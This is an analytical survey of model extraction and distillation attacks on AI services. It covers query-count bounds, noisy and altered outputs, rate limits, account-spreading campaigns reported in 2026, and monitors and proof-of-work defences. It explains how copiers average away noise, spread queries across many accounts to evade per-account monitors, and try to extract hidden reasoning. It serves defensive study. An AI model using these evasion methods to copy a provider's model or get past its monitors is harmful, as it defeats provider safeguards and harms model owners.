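Suppose a bank scores applicants on two features and accepts those whose weighted sum reaches a threshold. It refuses an applicant with values of 3 and 2 and reports that the closest values it would have accepted are 4 and 4. If the bank measures closeness by straight-line distance, the shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle. The change was 1 in the first feature and 2 in the second, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. The boundary passes through (4, 4), so the threshold is 4 + 2·4 = 12, and the applicant has learned the whole rule from a single answer.

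Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one counterfactual is enough to extract a linear classifier with any number of features, if the distance measure is mathematically smooth. A classifier with 20 features has 20 independent numbers to learn, or 400 bits at 20 bits each. A yes-or-no label provides at most 1 bit, so a copier using labels alone needs at least 400 queries. A counterfactual contains 20 numbers, which can hold 1,280 bits at 64 bits each, so the bound does not rule out extraction from a single answer.

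The choice of distance greatly affects how much a counterfactual reveals. If the bank adds up the absolute changes in all the features, the smallest change that flips the decision usually alters only one of them. The bank would tell the applicant above that 3 and 4.5 would have been enough. This gives one point on the boundary and shows that the second feature has the larger weight, but it doesn't give the ratio of the weights. Otto and colleagues show that p + 1 counterfactuals are enough for p features under distances of this kind, so 21 are enough for the classifier with 20 features.

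Some services return robust counterfactuals, which lie far enough inside the accepted region that small deviations don't change the outcome back. Otto and colleagues' method then needs about twice as many queries, because it adds one ordinary label query for each counterfactual.

They also calculate which decisions a copier can predict before recovering the rule. If a linear classifier accepts two applicants, it accepts everyone on the line between them. If it accepts one applicant and refuses another, it also refuses everyone beyond the refused applicant on the same line. A counterfactual lets the copier predict more decisions at once. The applicant with values of 3 and 2 was 2.24 from the boundary, so the bank must refuse everyone less than 2.24 from that applicant.

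## Noisy and altered outputs

A provider can also return complete answers but introduce errors, for example by occasionally flipping a label, adding random noise to a score, or rewording a text. Random errors raise the query bound by an amount that is easy to calculate, but they also affect customers who aren't trying to copy the model.

### How much a noisy answer can carry

Suppose a service answers yes-or-no questions and flips each answer with probability p, whatever the question. An answer has at most 1 bit of entropy. Someone who knew the hidden model completely would still not know whether the service had flipped a particular answer, and that uncertainty is h(p), the entropy of an event with probability p. The leak per answer is therefore at most

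1 − h(p) bits

This cap holds whatever the copier already knows, so we can use it directly in the query bound. The table shows the result for a copier who wants to find a threshold among 2^20 positions with a 1% chance of error.

| Share of answers flipped | Most bits per answer | Minimum number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 38 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 105 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 679 |
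| 49% | 0.0003 | about 68,000 |

Answers that are wrong 50% of the time carry no information. Above 50% they become informative again, and a service that is always wrong reveals a full bit per answer. Protecting a model with wrong answers badly degrades the service, which has to give every user wrong answers 40% of the time to make a copier send 34 times as many queries.

For a service that returns a number, the standard model of noise is Gaussian, meaning that the added amounts follow a bell curve. The cap is then

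½ log₂(1 + signal/noise) bits

where "noise" is the variance of the added amounts and "signal" is the variance of the true value, given what the copier knows. The query bound needs the largest signal the copier could face at any stage. If scores always lie between −10 and 10, their variance is at most 100, so noise with a variance of 1 limits each answer to 3.33 bits, however many digits the service prints. A linear model with 20 weights and a constant takes 21 exact answers to solve. At 16 bits per number the copier needs 336 bits, so with this noise the minimum rises to 101 queries.

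### Averaging away fresh noise

If the service adds new noise to every answer, a copier can ask the same question repeatedly and average the replies. Averaging k replies divides the noise variance by k. In the example above, one reply carries at most 3.33 bits and 100 replies to the same question carry at most 6.64 bits in total, so the last 99 together add about as much as the first.

For labels, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that majority voting defeats fresh noise at a predictable cost. Take any attack that needs q queries when the labels are correct. If the service errs with probability at most ρ on every input, and ρ is below one half, a copier can repeat each query and use the majority label. The number of queries grows by a factor of

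8/(1 − 2ρ)² × ln(q/δ)

and the noise adds at most δ to the chance of failure. For a given error rate, the factor grows only with the logarithm of q, so a model that takes many queries to copy gets little more protection than one that takes few.

The formula's constant is larger than necessary. For the threshold with 40% of answers flipped and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives 1,520 repeats of each of the 20 questions, or about 30,400 queries. About 265 repeats of each are enough, or 5,300 queries, compared with the minimum of 679. When ρ is close to one half, the number of queries needed with repetition and the minimum both grow as 1/(1 − 2ρ)², as with other weak signals, and they differ only in the constant and the logarithm.

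Chandrasekaran and colleagues also measured how many queries it took to extract a linear classifier with 64 features. It took 900 queries when the service returned correct labels and 36,546, costing $3.65 at Amazon's prices, when the service flipped 40% of the labels. This 41-fold increase is close to the 34-fold increase that the capacity formula gives, but the agreement is partly luck because they used different algorithms for the two cases.

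The proof assumes that the error rate is below one half by some fixed margin on every input. Noise that depends on the input can violate this. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defence that answers each query with a new linear classifier, drawn at random from a family of similar ones. These classifiers agree on clear cases but disagree near the boundary, where the label becomes almost a coin toss. Attacks that search for the boundary failed against this defence, but an older, non-adaptive kind of method still recovered the classifier.

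A copier can average out noise in a teacher's answers without repeating any question. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) shows how that noise reaches the student in linear regression. On the training inputs, the student's expected squared error relative to the teacher is the noise variance times the number of features, divided by the number of answers. With 20 features and a noise variance of 1, asking 10,000 different questions once each gives an expected error of 0.002, and so does asking 1,000 questions ten times each and averaging the replies.

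By their theorem, averaging k replies per input divides the noise in the student by k if the noise is Gaussian and independent. In small neural networks, using just two replies instead of one made the students much more consistent. The evidence from language models is weaker. The only noise there was the teacher's ordinary random sampling, and using five replies per question instead of one moved the students' answers closer to the correct ones (similarity rose from 0.319 to 0.365). But the variance between students, which fell in the simpler models, rose slightly from 0.015 to 0.017.

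### Noise that stays the same

A service can prevent an attacker from averaging out its noise over repeated queries by computing the noise from the query and a secret key. Repeating a query then always returns the same answer, whether or not it is correct, and reveals nothing new.

How much altering the answers protects a model depends on whether the answers are related to one another. Suppose the hidden model is a table of 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no entries, and the service has permanently flipped each one with probability 10%. The copier can read the whole altered table in 1,000 queries. Those answers carry at most 531 bits about the original, and further queries add none. The best possible copy agrees with the original on about 90% of the entries.

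In a threshold model, neighboring entries almost always have the same correct answer. Suppose the service permanently flips 10% of the answers to the 2^20 possible questions. A copier who wants to know whether the threshold lies above 500,000 learns nothing by asking about 500,000 again, but can ask about the next hundred numbers, whose answers were flipped independently. Unless the threshold lies among those numbers, the majority answer is almost certainly right.

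A copier can locate the threshold to within a few positions, but noise can hide its exact position. Two neighbouring thresholds differ on a single answer, and if the service has flipped that answer, the wrong threshold fits the answers better than the right one. The true threshold has a neighbour on each side, so there are two such answers, and at least one is flipped 19% of the time, even if the copier has asked all 2^20 questions. The copy is then usually wrong on only a handful of inputs out of a million, an error that would matter to few copiers.

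### Copying the altered model

Querying nearby inputs doesn't help if the service alters all the answers in the same way. In the extreme case, the service answers every query with a second model, which picks a different class from the hidden model on 5% of inputs.

A copier can copy the second model perfectly, and the number of queries needed depends only on that model. The finished copy will still disagree with the hidden model on 5% of inputs, and sending more queries won't reduce this error, which researchers call an error floor. Here the floor equals the distance between the two models, so honest customers also receive answers that differ from the hidden model's on 5% of inputs.

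A copier who can work out what the alteration does may get closer to the original than that. If the service adds £10,000 to every house valuation, a few actual sale prices could reveal the increase. A minimum error that no copier can avoid requires two possible hidden models that lead to the same answers. Rounding has this effect. If one model values a house at £196,000 and another at £204,000, a service that rounds to the nearest £10,000 reports £200,000 in both cases. Any figure the copier chooses is at least £4,000 out for one of the two models. An honest customer who reads £200,000 is also £4,000 out.

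Altering a service's outputs can hurt copiers without hurting customers if the two use different parts of the answer. For example, a service could keep the top label and scramble the other probabilities. Customers who read only the label would notice nothing, while a copier would lose the benefit of soft labels. The copier could still learn from the top labels, so it would need more queries, but the scrambling would not limit how well the copy can reproduce the service's decisions.

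A service can also try to alter only the answers that go to copiers. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how useful each query to an image classifier would be to a copier and keeps a running total for each class. Once a total passes a threshold, the service returns probabilities designed to push the copier's training in the wrong direction. This can raise the lower bound on queries without a matching increase in harm to customers, but only as far as the service can tell the two groups apart. The queries that the method rates as most sensitive are typical examples of a class, which ordinary customers might also send.

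### Claims that noise makes distillation impossible

Two papers from NeurIPS 2025 workshops make stronger claims. According to its abstract, *Fundamental Limits of Language Model Distillation under Stochastic Output Perturbations* derives lower bounds on a student's error in terms of the size of the noise and the number of queries. The abstract also claims that, for "certain perturbation mechanisms", no student limited to a polynomial number of queries can get its error below some constant.

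Noisy or altered outputs could plausibly keep a copy's error above a constant floor, but this depends on the mechanism. Fresh label flips can't do so if the correct label stays more likely by a fixed margin and the model takes only polynomially many queries to copy without noise. The copier can repeat each query and take the majority answer, which still takes only polynomially many queries. Permanent flips in a table of unrelated entries do create a constant floor. So does a service that always answers from an altered model, as long as the copier can't work out the original. In both cases, honest customers get the same errors.

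The other paper, *Un-Distillable LLMs via Entropy-Perturbed Logits*, claims to present models that are provably impossible to distil. Its abstract describes a lower bound on the student's error that grows at least as fast as the square of the alteration's strength, and reports experiments in which students' losses stayed above that bound.

A quadratic floor on the student's error can arise without any special mechanism. Suppose the hidden model gives two tokens equal probability and the service reports 0.6 and 0.4. A student that reproduces the reported numbers perfectly has a KL divergence of 0.029 bits from the original. If the service reports 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence is 0.007 bits, so halving the alteration cuts the error to about a quarter. A customer who relies on the reported probabilities has the same error. Calling such a model "un-distillable" overstates the protection, because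 an alteration too small for customers to notice gives a floor close to zero, and a student can miss the teacher's exact probabilities and still learn most of its skills.

### A defence built on mutual information

*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for services that return logits and justifies it with mutual information. The defence is meant to reduce I(X; Z | Y), where X is the text so far, Z is the teacher's logits and Y is the correct next token. This quantity measures how much the logits reveal about the text beyond what the correct token reveals.

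This is information about the input, which the copier wrote or at least has in full, whereas the leak in the query bound is information about the hidden model. The two can move in opposite directions. A service that returned only the correct label would score zero on Fang and colleagues' measure, yet a copier who didn't know the right answers would learn one from every query. A service that returned the number of letters in each input would score well above zero but reveal nothing about any hidden model. The measure makes more sense in the setting of their experiments, where the student already has the correct answers and the logits are useful only for what they add.

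Fang and colleagues' service multiplies the logits by a fixed matrix before returning them. They prove that no matrix can increase the measure. An invertible matrix doesn't reduce it either, because the altered logits still contain all the information in the originals. Nearly every matrix of the form they use (the identity plus a low-rank correction) is invertible, and with such a matrix the harm to students has to come from how students learn. They train the matrix partly to turn the student's updates away from the direction the original logits would have given, and in one run the angle between the updates and that direction levelled off at about 102 degrees.

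On 500 competition mathematics problems, the defence lowered the teacher's score from 53.8% to 50.4% and that of a student with 3 billion parameters from 50.8% to 44.0%. Fang and colleagues also trained the same student on correct solutions alone, without the teacher's logits, and it scored 49.4%. The original logits therefore added only 1.4 points to the student's score, or up to 3.2 with the other distillation methods they tried. A copier can always train without the logits, so the defence could deny it at most those few points, while lowering the accuracy honest customers get by 3.4 points. With 500 problems, chance could account for a good part of these differences.

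On easier school mathematics problems, the same student still benefited from the altered logits. It scored 68.4% without any logits, 71.7% with the altered ones and 73.1% with the originals. A smaller student, trained with a different distillation method, did much worse with the altered logits (51.0%) than with none (58.8%). An alteration that targets how students learn can evidently work on one student and largely fail on another.

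Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025), in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, used a related measure to train image classifiers. Their method trains a classifier to give every picture of a beaver, for example, nearly the same probabilities, with "beaver" close to certain, so that the soft labels contain little information beyond the class. They call a classifier undistillable if no student trained on its probabilities is more accurate than a student trained without a teacher on slightly softened correct labels. On three image datasets, their classifiers met this standard against every distillation method they tested. They were also more accurate than classifiers trained in the usual way, so customers who want only the label lose no accuracy.

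That trade-off is better than most, but the definition is narrow. It covers only a student model that already has the correct labels and is trained for task accuracy. It gives no lower bound on the number of hard labels someone would need to copy the classifier's decisions, including its mistakes.

### Tests on altered text

Most language-model services return text, and the best comparison of defences for these services is an experiment in *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026). Jiang applied nine alterations to the same 10,000 answers from a 14-billion-parameter teacher, on questions covering mathematics, programming and general instructions, and then trained a separate 7-billion-parameter student on each altered set. The table shows the strongest version of each alteration. Its last column gives the score of the altered answers themselves, which are what an honest customer would receive.

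| Alteration | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Honest customer, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Free paraphrase by another model | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| 30% of answers deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

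Paraphrasing did not measurably harm the student, but it damaged the code that customers received because the paraphrasing model introduced errors. Deliberate mistakes lowered the mathematics score by 18 points for customers and by about one point for the student. This fits the theory of fresh noise, since the student sees thousands of different problems and mistakes with no common pattern largely average out.

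Removing the reasoning is the only alteration that clearly worked, and it worked only for mathematics. Programming scores didn't fall, and Jiang suggests this may be because a finished program already contains the reasoning a student needs.

However, the size of the effect in mathematics is hard to interpret. Jiang notes that 31.4% is well below the student's score before any distillation, so training on bare answers had taught it to skip steps it could already carry out. A copier could avoid this loss by not using the answers. The customers' drop from 78.4% to 12.6% is also odd, because Jiang removed the reasoning after the teacher had finished writing, which shouldn't change whether the final answer is right. The drop suggests that the removal also lost or damaged many final answers, and the student trained on what was left. A service that hides its reasoning and delivers the answer intact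 would presumably harm its customers far less, and might harm copiers less too. OpenAI, for example, returns summaries of its models' reasoning in place of the original.

The table also has no score for the student before distillation, so it doesn't show how much the student gained from the teacher. If the gain was small, even a good defence would have had little to remove. Jiang tested only one pair of models, both from the Qwen family, and only a copier who asks each question once and uses every answer as given. Jiang expects more careful copiers to do better, so a defence's failure in this test is stronger evidence than its success.

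*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that rewriting a teacher's reasoning can harm students when it is designed to. Students got worse after training on the rewritten reasoning, including two that were already capable before distillation. The harm depended on rewriting the reasoning in a separate step. When the researchers gave the teacher a similar instruction, to solve the problems in obscure technical language from the start, students stayed within 3% of the accuracy they reached with normal reasoning. These results don't contradict Jiang's, because Jiang's paraphrasing model was told only to keep the content correct.

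### What a defence has to specify

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) shows how hard it can be to tell whether such a defence works. The method uses a hidden second model to change the teacher's token probabilities as it writes, favouring tokens that should make a student worse. As Fang and colleagues describe it, the method computes the direction of the alteration once, in advance, so the same preceding text leads to the same altered probabilities. In the terms used here, the service is therefore answering with an altered model, although the paper contrasts its method with defences that apply a fixed alteration and likens its own output to a moving target.

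In the original tests, the method cut students' accuracy by about 40% at the cost of a 20% drop in the teacher's. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, evaluated it again under several assumptions about the copier. Depending on the assumption, the damage to students ranged from that 40% down to a few per cent. They conclude that a figure like 40% describes the defence together with an assumed copier, and that anyone who claims protection should state three things about that copier:

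- The query budget is the total number of queries the copier can send.
- The data budget is the number of different prompts the copier has.
- The interface profile describes what the copier can control in a query, what the provider does to the model's output before returning it, and what the answer contains.

Earlier work on extraction usually gave only the first of these. The difference between the first two matters for noise because it determines how many answers to the same prompt a copier can average. With 10,000 prompts and 50,000 queries, a copier can send each prompt five times. All 50,000 answers can add information if the noise is drawn anew for each query, but only 10,000 can if the noise is fixed for each prompt.

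Libon and colleagues recommend setting the budgets by what a copier could afford, given the cost of alternatives such as training a similar model from scratch, rather than by the size of a convenient test set. They also propose a minimum based on honest customers. If a defence makes some answers wrong, customers will ask again until they get a right one, and a copier should be allowed at least as many attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds 80% of the time, a customer needs 1.25 attempts per question on average, so a test with 10,000 prompts should allow at least 12,500 queries. This minimum rises as the defence alters answers more strongly.

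The interface profile should match the service that will use the defence, and the provider should repeat the test whenever the service changes. The query bound depends on the same details because they determine the maximum information an answer can leak. It also depends on what the copier already knows, which the three items do not cover.

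## Rate-limited outputs

A rate limit caps the number of queries that a customer can send in a given time. The answers stay complete and accurate, so customers who need few of them lose nothing. Dividing the query bound by the number of queries the copier can send each day gives a minimum time:

days ≥ (bits the copy needs) / (accounts × queries per account per day × bits per answer)

For example, the copier with last month's version of the shop's model is missing 10,000 bits, and each changed price supplies 10, so the copier needs at least 1,000 queries. If the shop allows 100 queries per account per day, this takes at least ten days with one account, or one day with ten accounts.

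The time bound can be as loose as the query bound it comes from. Ito and colleagues used 5.3 billion queries to copy a digit classifier from labels, while the query bound was 130,000. At 1,000 queries a day from one account, the bound implies at least 130 days, but the attack would take about 14,500 years. With 25,000 accounts, the attack would take seven months.

### What a limit leaves unchanged

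A rate limit doesn't change how many bits the copy needs or how many each answer leaks, and the copier keeps everything it has learned. Libon and colleagues don't count computation on the copier's own machines, so a copier can retrain overnight and choose better questions for the next day. If the limit counts queries instead of tokens, the copier can also ask for longer answers. A hundred queries yield 5,000 tokens if each answer is 50 tokens long, and 500,000 if each is 5,000.

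A rate limit therefore only delays the copier, unless the provider also caps the total number of queries or replaces the model before the copier finishes. If the shop allowed each customer 500 queries in total, a copier with one account could learn at most half of the 10,000 missing bits.

Replacement works only if the model changes faster than the copier can read it. Suppose the shop changes 1,000 prices every month and announces which ones. At 100 queries a day, the copier catches up on the tenth day and stays up to date for the rest of the month. At 20 a day, it gets through only 600 changes a month and falls further behind.

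Language models are harder to protect this way because a new version usually keeps most of the old one's skills, so a copier who wants those skills can still use what it learned from the old version. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax was collecting answers from Claude when a new Claude model came out, and redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

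Rate-limiting someone who is copying a model may not make the copy worse. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compared four methods of copying language models with budgets from 100 to 10,000 queries. One method's copies were about equally capable at every budget, and another's became markedly less capable as the budget rose from 1,000 to 10,000 queries.

### Accounts, organisations and everyone

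The provider limits the number of queries per account and has some control over the bits per answer, but the copier decides how many accounts to use. The limit has to be high enough for honest customers, and a copier with 1,000 accounts can make 1,000 times as many queries as the limit allows for one.

Providers can instead set a limit for a whole organisation, which helps if they know which accounts belong together. But a large company's allowance has to be large enough to cover all its employees and automated systems. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes how someone used one organisation's stolen access keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours. The thief wanted to resell the access, but someone copying a model could have collected answers at the same rate.

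Only an overall limit, shared by all customers, makes extra accounts useless. *Big Bird* (2025), a study of privacy budgets on the web, similarly found that additional fake websites gained an attacker nothing once a shared budget had become the bottleneck. For a model provider, though, a shared limit low enough to stop a copier would also turn away paying customers.

Accounts are cheap partly because many people besides copiers want them. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells access to American models to people in China, where the companies don't offer them. The buyers include students, developers and hobbyists, some of whom pay 70 to 90% less than the official price. Some resellers also record their customers' queries and answers and sell them to companies that train models. A copier who buys these records needs no accounts, so the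 time bound has to count every query whose answer reaches the copier, whoever sent it.

Closing accounts limits the total number of queries each one can make, not just the number per day. If the provider closes each account after 670 queries, a copier who wants 59 million answers needs about 88,000 accounts, and the price of an account determines what the copy costs. How quickly the provider detects copying then matters as much as the daily limit. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested monitors on real chat traffic and found that those examining one account at a time caught almost none of the campaigns spread over many accounts, while those comparing groups of accounts caught many. A rate limit gives monitors that compare accounts more time to detect a campaign before the copier has enough answers.

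### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each a query with its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google described a smaller campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

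The reported number of exchanges soon grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and over 23 million to Moonshot. It attributes 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported on 30 September that operators had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. Those users were part of a cluster of over 15,000 that OpenAI had shut down by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

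The providers reported these counts themselves, and the accused dispute some of the claims. China's Ministry of Commerce said US allegations of this kind lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

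Where a provider gave both the number of accounts and the period, we can work out how heavily each account was used. The figures in the first Alibaba row come from Uren's report of a letter that Anthropic sent to US lawmakers in June.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, 24–25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Moonshot, requests passed on to Claude | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
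| Xiaomi, requests to Claude | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |

Someone coding with a chatbot all afternoon can easily send more than 26 requests. Judging by the averages, a limit of 50 requests a day per account would have affected only the last row, cutting those 3,500 accounts from 3 million requests a day to 175,000. But with the 25,000 accounts it used in the spring, Alibaba could still have sent 1.25 million a day.

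### Could the answers contain the whole model?

Anthropic doesn't publish its models' parameter counts, so suppose the hidden model has a trillion parameters. If a full reconstruction takes 1 bit per parameter, about what Qiu and colleagues' code needed for some student models, the copy needs 10^12 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, so an exchange that returns 1,000 tokens carries at most 17,000 bits.

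The figure of 1,000 tokens is a guess, but its order of magnitude fits one official description. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) refers to "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges".

On these assumptions, the 16 million exchanges reported in February carried at most 2.7 × 10^11 bits, about a quarter of what a full reconstruction needs. Google's 100,000 requests carried at most 1.7 × 10^9 bits, or 0.17%. Neither set of queries could have reconstructed the whole model. The bound would no longer rule out reconstruction from the February exchanges if they returned more than about 3,700 tokens on average. That is possible, since the reasoning traces used for s1 averaged about 5,000.

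Alibaba's 151 million exchanges could have carried up to 2.6 × 10^12 bits, so this calculation doesn't rule out full reconstruction, but a tighter one probably does. The figure of 17 bits per token applies if the copier finds every possible token equally likely, but a company with its own language model can predict most of an answer. For a finished campaign, the average surprisal under the copier's predictions also limits the information received, and it would have to be at least 6.6 bits per token for the total to reach 10^12 bits. At a more realistic 1.5 bits per token, the total is 2.3 × 10^11 bits. Longer exchanges could raise it above 10^12, although much of that would be randomness from sampling.

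Under the same assumptions, full reconstruction takes at least 59 million exchanges. At 50 exchanges a day per account, that would take at least 3,200 years with one account or 47 days with 25,000.

A copier who wants a set of skills may need only a tiny fraction of the model's bits, so none of this shows that the campaigns failed. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic also says its own research found that distillation significantly improved a student's coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It doesn't give scores for the Qwen models with and without the transcripts, so we can't tell how much they gained. But s1's large improvement in mathematics came from 1,000 traces, selected from about 59,000 questions sent to Gemini. Google's case involved more requests than those 59,000, and the two-day peak at OpenAI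 involved more than a quarter of that number.

Not every exchange is a training example, either. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and a grade from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, however useful it is for reinforcement learning. Anthropic found that Zhipu, another Chinese company, used most of its 3 million exchanges over ten days to clean up outputs it had already collected. The 16,000 requests OpenAI reported were attempts to obtain hidden reasoning, and OpenAI didn't disclose how many succeeded.

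Blocking attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning can slow a copier more than a query limit does. In OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had generated for an earlier prompt. They succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, recovering one hidden reasoning trace would take 500 tries on average instead of about two. A copier who found a method that worked reliably would avoid most of this delay.

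An internal study described in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* suggests that reasoning traces are worth protecting. Student models trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than those trained on summaries of it.

### Warnings based on information gain

Under a limit on the number of queries, a repeated question counts the same as a revealing one. In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) designed a monitor that instead estimates how much of a hidden model each customer has learned. They tested it on decision trees, which sort each input by a series of simple questions until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf.

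The monitor trains its own tree on the queries and answers of one customer. It then runs a set of labelled test examples through that tree and calculates

information gain = H(labels) − average H(labels within a leaf)

where leaves with more examples count for more. The customer's "extraction status" is this gain divided by the gain of the owner's tree.

Suppose the test set has 50 important and 50 unimportant emails, so the labels have an entropy of 1 bit. The customer's tree puts 45 important and 5 unimportant emails in one leaf and the reverse in the other. Each leaf has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the gain is 0.531 bits. If the owner's tree separates the emails perfectly, the extraction status is only 53%, although the customer's tree classifies 90% of the emails correctly. An owner who waited for a status of 80% would not yet have been warned.

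The measure can also be too high. If every test email landed in a different leaf, each leaf would have zero entropy and the status would be 100%, even if the tree's labels were wrong. This is a risk with small test sets. One of the four datasets, a survey about how people like their steak, had only 412 records, and the monitor's test sets contained 5 to 10% of each dataset.

Because customers might work together, the monitor looks for the group whose combined queries reveal the most. Testing every group of five among ten customers would require building 252 trees. Kesarwani and colleagues instead build up the group one customer at a time, each time adding the customer who raises the total most, which requires 40 trees.

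They demonstrated this with ten simulated copiers, each running Tramèr and colleagues' attack on decision trees. A second version of the monitor measured how much of the input space the queries covered. After 1,000 queries each, it gave a status of 28% for one copier, 51% for the best three together and 69% for the best five. Five copiers learned less than five times as much as one because their queries overlapped. A copier who divided the work between accounts would waste fewer queries, so the simulation probably understates what coordination can achieve.

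Kesarwani and colleagues left neural networks to future work. A monitor of this kind also can't measure what a customer knew beforehand. A student model like s1 would have a low extraction status after 1,000 answers, because those answers supplied little of its ability.

### Charging for information with computing time

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, proposed making customers spend computing time in exchange for information. Before the service releases an answer, the customer must find a string that, when combined with the service's own string and put through a hash function, gives an output starting with k zeros. This takes 2^k tries on average, or about a million for 20 zeros and 270 million for 28. The service can check the solution with one try.

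The number of zeros depends on an estimate of how much the customer has learned. To make this estimate, the provider trains 50 to 250 extra classifiers on its data and has them vote on every query. Each query adds more to the estimate when the classifiers disagree than when they agree. The provider compares the customer's total with an ordinary customer's total after the same number of queries, and makes the puzzles harder as the gap grows.

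Dziedzic and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the results included these:

| What the copier sends | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable photographs, plus unlabelled ones for training | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
| Suitable photographs, like an ordinary customer | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
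| Photographs from another collection | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| Photographs from another collection | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Generated images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The puzzles made some copiers more than 100 times slower, but the one who made the best copy waited only 31 seconds longer. That copier sent typical photographs, on which the extra classifiers mostly agreed. The classifiers' disagreement is a reasonable guide to how much a label reveals to someone who already knows the task, but a label they all agree on can still provide 3.32 bits of information to a copier who has photographs but no labels. The delay therefore depends mostly on how unusual the queries are, and an honest customer with unusual photographs would be slowed too.

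Even the large slowdowns are modest in absolute terms. A copier can wait a day for a copy with 87.8% accuracy, or spread the puzzles over several computers. If a campaign already pays for millions of long answers, the cost of solving puzzles matters only if it is large compared with the cost of those answers.

Splitting queries between accounts also lowers the price, since the service keeps a separate total for each customer. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest charging for each query on its own instead, so that 1,000 queries cost the same from one account as from 1,000, but they left this untested. Later defences still face the same difficulty:

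- *ADAGE* (2025), which protects models that analyse networks of connected items, was tested against copiers with several accounts. For services that return labels or probabilities, it recommends the same charge per query.
- *D-ADD* (2025) judges a customer by at most the last 64 queries. It concedes that copiers can spread their queries, but argues that they would need thousands of accounts. The campaigns of 2026 had thousands.

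Under a strict information budget, a provider would stop answering a customer who had received a fixed number of bits. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) keeps a similar count of bits, but to protect a customer's private document from a cloud service. The right limit is hard to choose for a hidden language model. The traces used to train s1 contained at most 84 million bits, or 5 million tokens. If the limit were set at that amount, an honest customer who received 50 answers a day of 1,000 tokens each would reach it in 100 days, while a copier using 100 accounts at the same rate could collect as much in one day.
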